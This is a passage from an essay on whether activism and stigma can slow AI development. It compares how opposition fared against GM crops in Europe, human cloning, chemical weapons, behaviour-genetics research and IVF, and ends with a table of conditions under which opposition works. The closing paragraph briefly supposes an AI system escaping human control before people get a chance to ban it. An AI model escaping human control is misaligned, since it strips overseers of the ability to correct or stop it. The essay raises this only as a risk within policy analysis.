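Field trials, which a company has to run before it can apply to sell a crop, fell sharply in Europe. The European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008) counts 264 notifications of trials in 1997, 56 in 2002 and 111 in 2007. In the United States, where regulators kept approving GM crops, notifications peaked at 1,141 in 2002. Only the trends can be compared, because American companies had to notify every year, while European companies could cover several years in one notification. Companies had the same technology in both places, so cost or technical difficulty can't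 explain why trials collapsed only in Europe.

It is harder to say how much of this the protesters caused. *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protests raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. This estimate is a judgement by someone who had joined protests against AI and spent a few hours researching each case.

The decline also changed who did the research. Public institutes and universities submitted around half of the notifications in 2002 and 15% in 2007, while the share from large companies rose from around 35% in 2003 to almost 80%. The Commission suggests several reasons, including the cost of complying with regulation and of protecting trials from vandals, which large companies can more easily afford. Burdensome rules on AI could favour the largest companies in the same way.

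Moral disapproval of GM crops did not spread as far as Miller's theory would suggest. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) describes strong public support for medical uses of biotechnology while Europeans were rejecting its use in food. Spain is a major consumer of GM animal feed, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), so the stigma attached to GM food in supermarkets did not extend to animal feed.

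Opponents kept GM crops almost entirely out of European fields for more than 25 years, but they did not stop the technology. Farmers worldwide grew a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, with the United States and Brazil the largest growers (AgriBusiness Global, *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*). The EU grows about 0.1 million hectares, nearly all of it in Spain, and has approved only one GM crop for cultivation. Its position is softening, with new rules that came into force in July 2026 exempting certain gene-edited plants from the stricter law on GM organisms (Osborne Clarke, 2026).

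### Human reproductive cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. European governments began signing a treaty against it in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and the United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has produced a verified human clone.

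People objected to human cloning on moral grounds from the start. In Gallup's polls, more than four in five Americans regularly say it is morally wrong. Scientists disapproved too, so anyone who tried it risked their career as well as prosecution. Grace points out that countries also mostly avoid genetically altering people, without having explicitly agreed to, and that China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes.

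But cloning a person would have been very difficult anyway. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and scientists didn't clone a monkey by the same method until 2018. Hardly anyone wanted a cloned child either. Most people who struggle to have children want a child related to them, which in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can often provide, and few want a copy of themselves. Researchers could also still use the technique on livestock, pets and embryos grown for stem cells, so a ban on cloned babies did little to restrict their work. Moral condemnation may well have prevented some attempts, but there was very little money or ambition behind human cloning in the first place.

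### Chemical weapons

Many governments agreed in 1899 not to fire shells filled with poison gas. Germany still released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, and both sides used gas for the rest of the First World War, killing about 90,000 soldiers. Public revulsion helped produce the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep making them.

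Countries kept making chemical weapons despite public condemnation. German chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the 1930s, and the United States and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tonnes during the Cold War. A ban on development and production, with inspections, took effect only in 1997, and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in 2023. Condemnation therefore limited the use of chemical weapons long before it limited their development, and development is what matters to people who fear superintelligence.

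The weapons were also fairly easy to give up. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why coordination fails, describes them as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional weapons, which can serve most of the same purposes. Fear of retaliation mattered too. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and Syria used it against rebel areas in 2013 and again after joining the 1997 ban. None of the victims could easily retaliate in kind. If moral stigma had been the main reason for restraint, one would expect fewer attacks on people who couldn't retaliate.

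Stigma may not stop a country from developing biological weapons if there are no inspections. The 1972 treaty against them has no verification system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme.

### Behaviour genetics

Miller's example of successful stigma comes from research fields rather than a technology. He says activists greatly slowed behaviour genetics, evolutionary psychology and research on intelligence by deterring students, cutting off government funding and keeping the work out of leading journals.

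The largest studies in behaviour genetics have grown a great deal. In 2013 *Science* published a search for genetic variants linked to how long people stay in education, a sensitive subject because it is so closely related to intelligence. That study covered about 127,000 people. Similar studies covered 1.1 million people in 2018 and 3 million in 2022. Both appeared in *Nature Genetics*, so leading journals have continued to publish work in the field.

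The field might have grown faster without the stigma. For comparison, the largest study of the genetics of height, a topic that offends almost nobody, covered 5.4 million people in 2022. But nearly every medical study measures height and many don't ask about education, so the gap in size may have nothing to do with stigma. Stigma could also have steered researchers away from particular questions, such as differences between ethnic groups, without shrinking the field. Grace thinks stigma has slowed research on intelligence but isn't sure that anything of economic value was lost.

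Reading DNA became far cheaper over the same years, and large health databases let researchers study millions of people without recruiting them. The researchers who kept working despite the disapproval could therefore do much more than their predecessors. Similarly, AI now lets AI companies do more with fewer programmers.

### A technology that spread anyway

Looking only at technologies that people restrained makes opposition seem effective. A reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism* worried about the opposite bias, that people forget successful opposition because the defeated technology later seems doomed from the start. Neither bias is easy to measure. A better test is to compare technologies that met similar objections but had different outcomes, such as IVF and cloning.

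Critics of IVF also accused scientists of playing God and treating children as products. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought making babies this way went against God's will. The Vatican condemned IVF in 1987, and the US government has largely refused to fund research on human embryos. Yet more than 10 million people have been born through IVF since the first in 1978.

The main difference was demand. Infertile couples badly wanted children and would pay for IVF themselves, so private clinics could manage without government research money. The first birth also showed people a healthy baby where they had imagined a monster. In a Gallup poll that year, about 60% of Americans approved of IVF. Polls may overstate the strength of moral opposition to a technology nobody has used, which is a reason for caution about the quarter of Americans who call creating AI wrong regardless of its benefits.

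### When opposition works

Five conditions could plausibly help opponents. AI meets some of them:

| | Visible sites | Few suppliers or buyers | Good substitutes | Low military value | Agreement between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GM crops in Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within the EU |
| Human cloning | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
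| Chemical weapons | Partly | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes, since 1997 |
| IVF, which spread | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI | For now | For now | Partly | No | No |

Having good substitutes is the only condition that all four restrained technologies met and IVF did not. IVF has no military value either, so low military value doesn't distinguish it from the other four. International agreement seems to matter more for how widely a technology is restrained. Governments almost everywhere condemned cloning and chemical weapons, and both are rare almost everywhere, while GM crops disappeared from most of Europe but thrived in Brazil. Five cases are far too few to prove any of this, and several of the entries could fairly be disputed.

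Large profits don't guarantee that a technology will survive. In 2010 Germany passed a law extending the lives of its nuclear plants, which *Efficacy of AI Activism* says offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. The government reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last plants closed in 2023. But Germany could get electricity from other sources, including its neighbours.

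Whether AI has a substitute depends on which AI people want to stop. Someone who uses a chatbot every day would miss it, and a company whose rivals use AI may feel it has no alternative. But nobody has superintelligence yet, and narrower systems might provide many of the benefits people hope to get from it, such as new drugs. Opponents of superintelligence therefore have a better chance than opponents of AI in general, if they can persuade people to accept narrower systems instead.

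AI's opponents currently benefit because AI development depends on visible sites and a few suppliers. Data centres are hard to hide, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments could track AI chips because making them is complex and few places do it. Opponents could lose both advantages. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that although most AI chips are in American data centres, the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Developers might also find ways to train AI with much less data and fewer chips. People learn from far less data than current AI systems do, which suggests that better methods exist.

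Military value is the hardest condition for opponents to overcome. AI that can break into a well-defended computer network is useful to every army and intelligence service. The United States classified encryption as a munition and restricted its private use until 1996, while its own agencies kept using it. A government alarmed by AI could likewise restrict it for everyone but itself. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that leading in AI brings a country prestige rather than the disgrace of leading in nerve gas, so a government that holds back may look weak.

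Opponents of AI may also have less time. People used nuclear power, GM crops and poison gas before restricting them, so they could learn from what went wrong. A ban on chemical weapons, enforced through inspections, took effect 82 years after the chlorine attack at Ypres. If an AI system escaped human control, people might not get a later chance to ban it.
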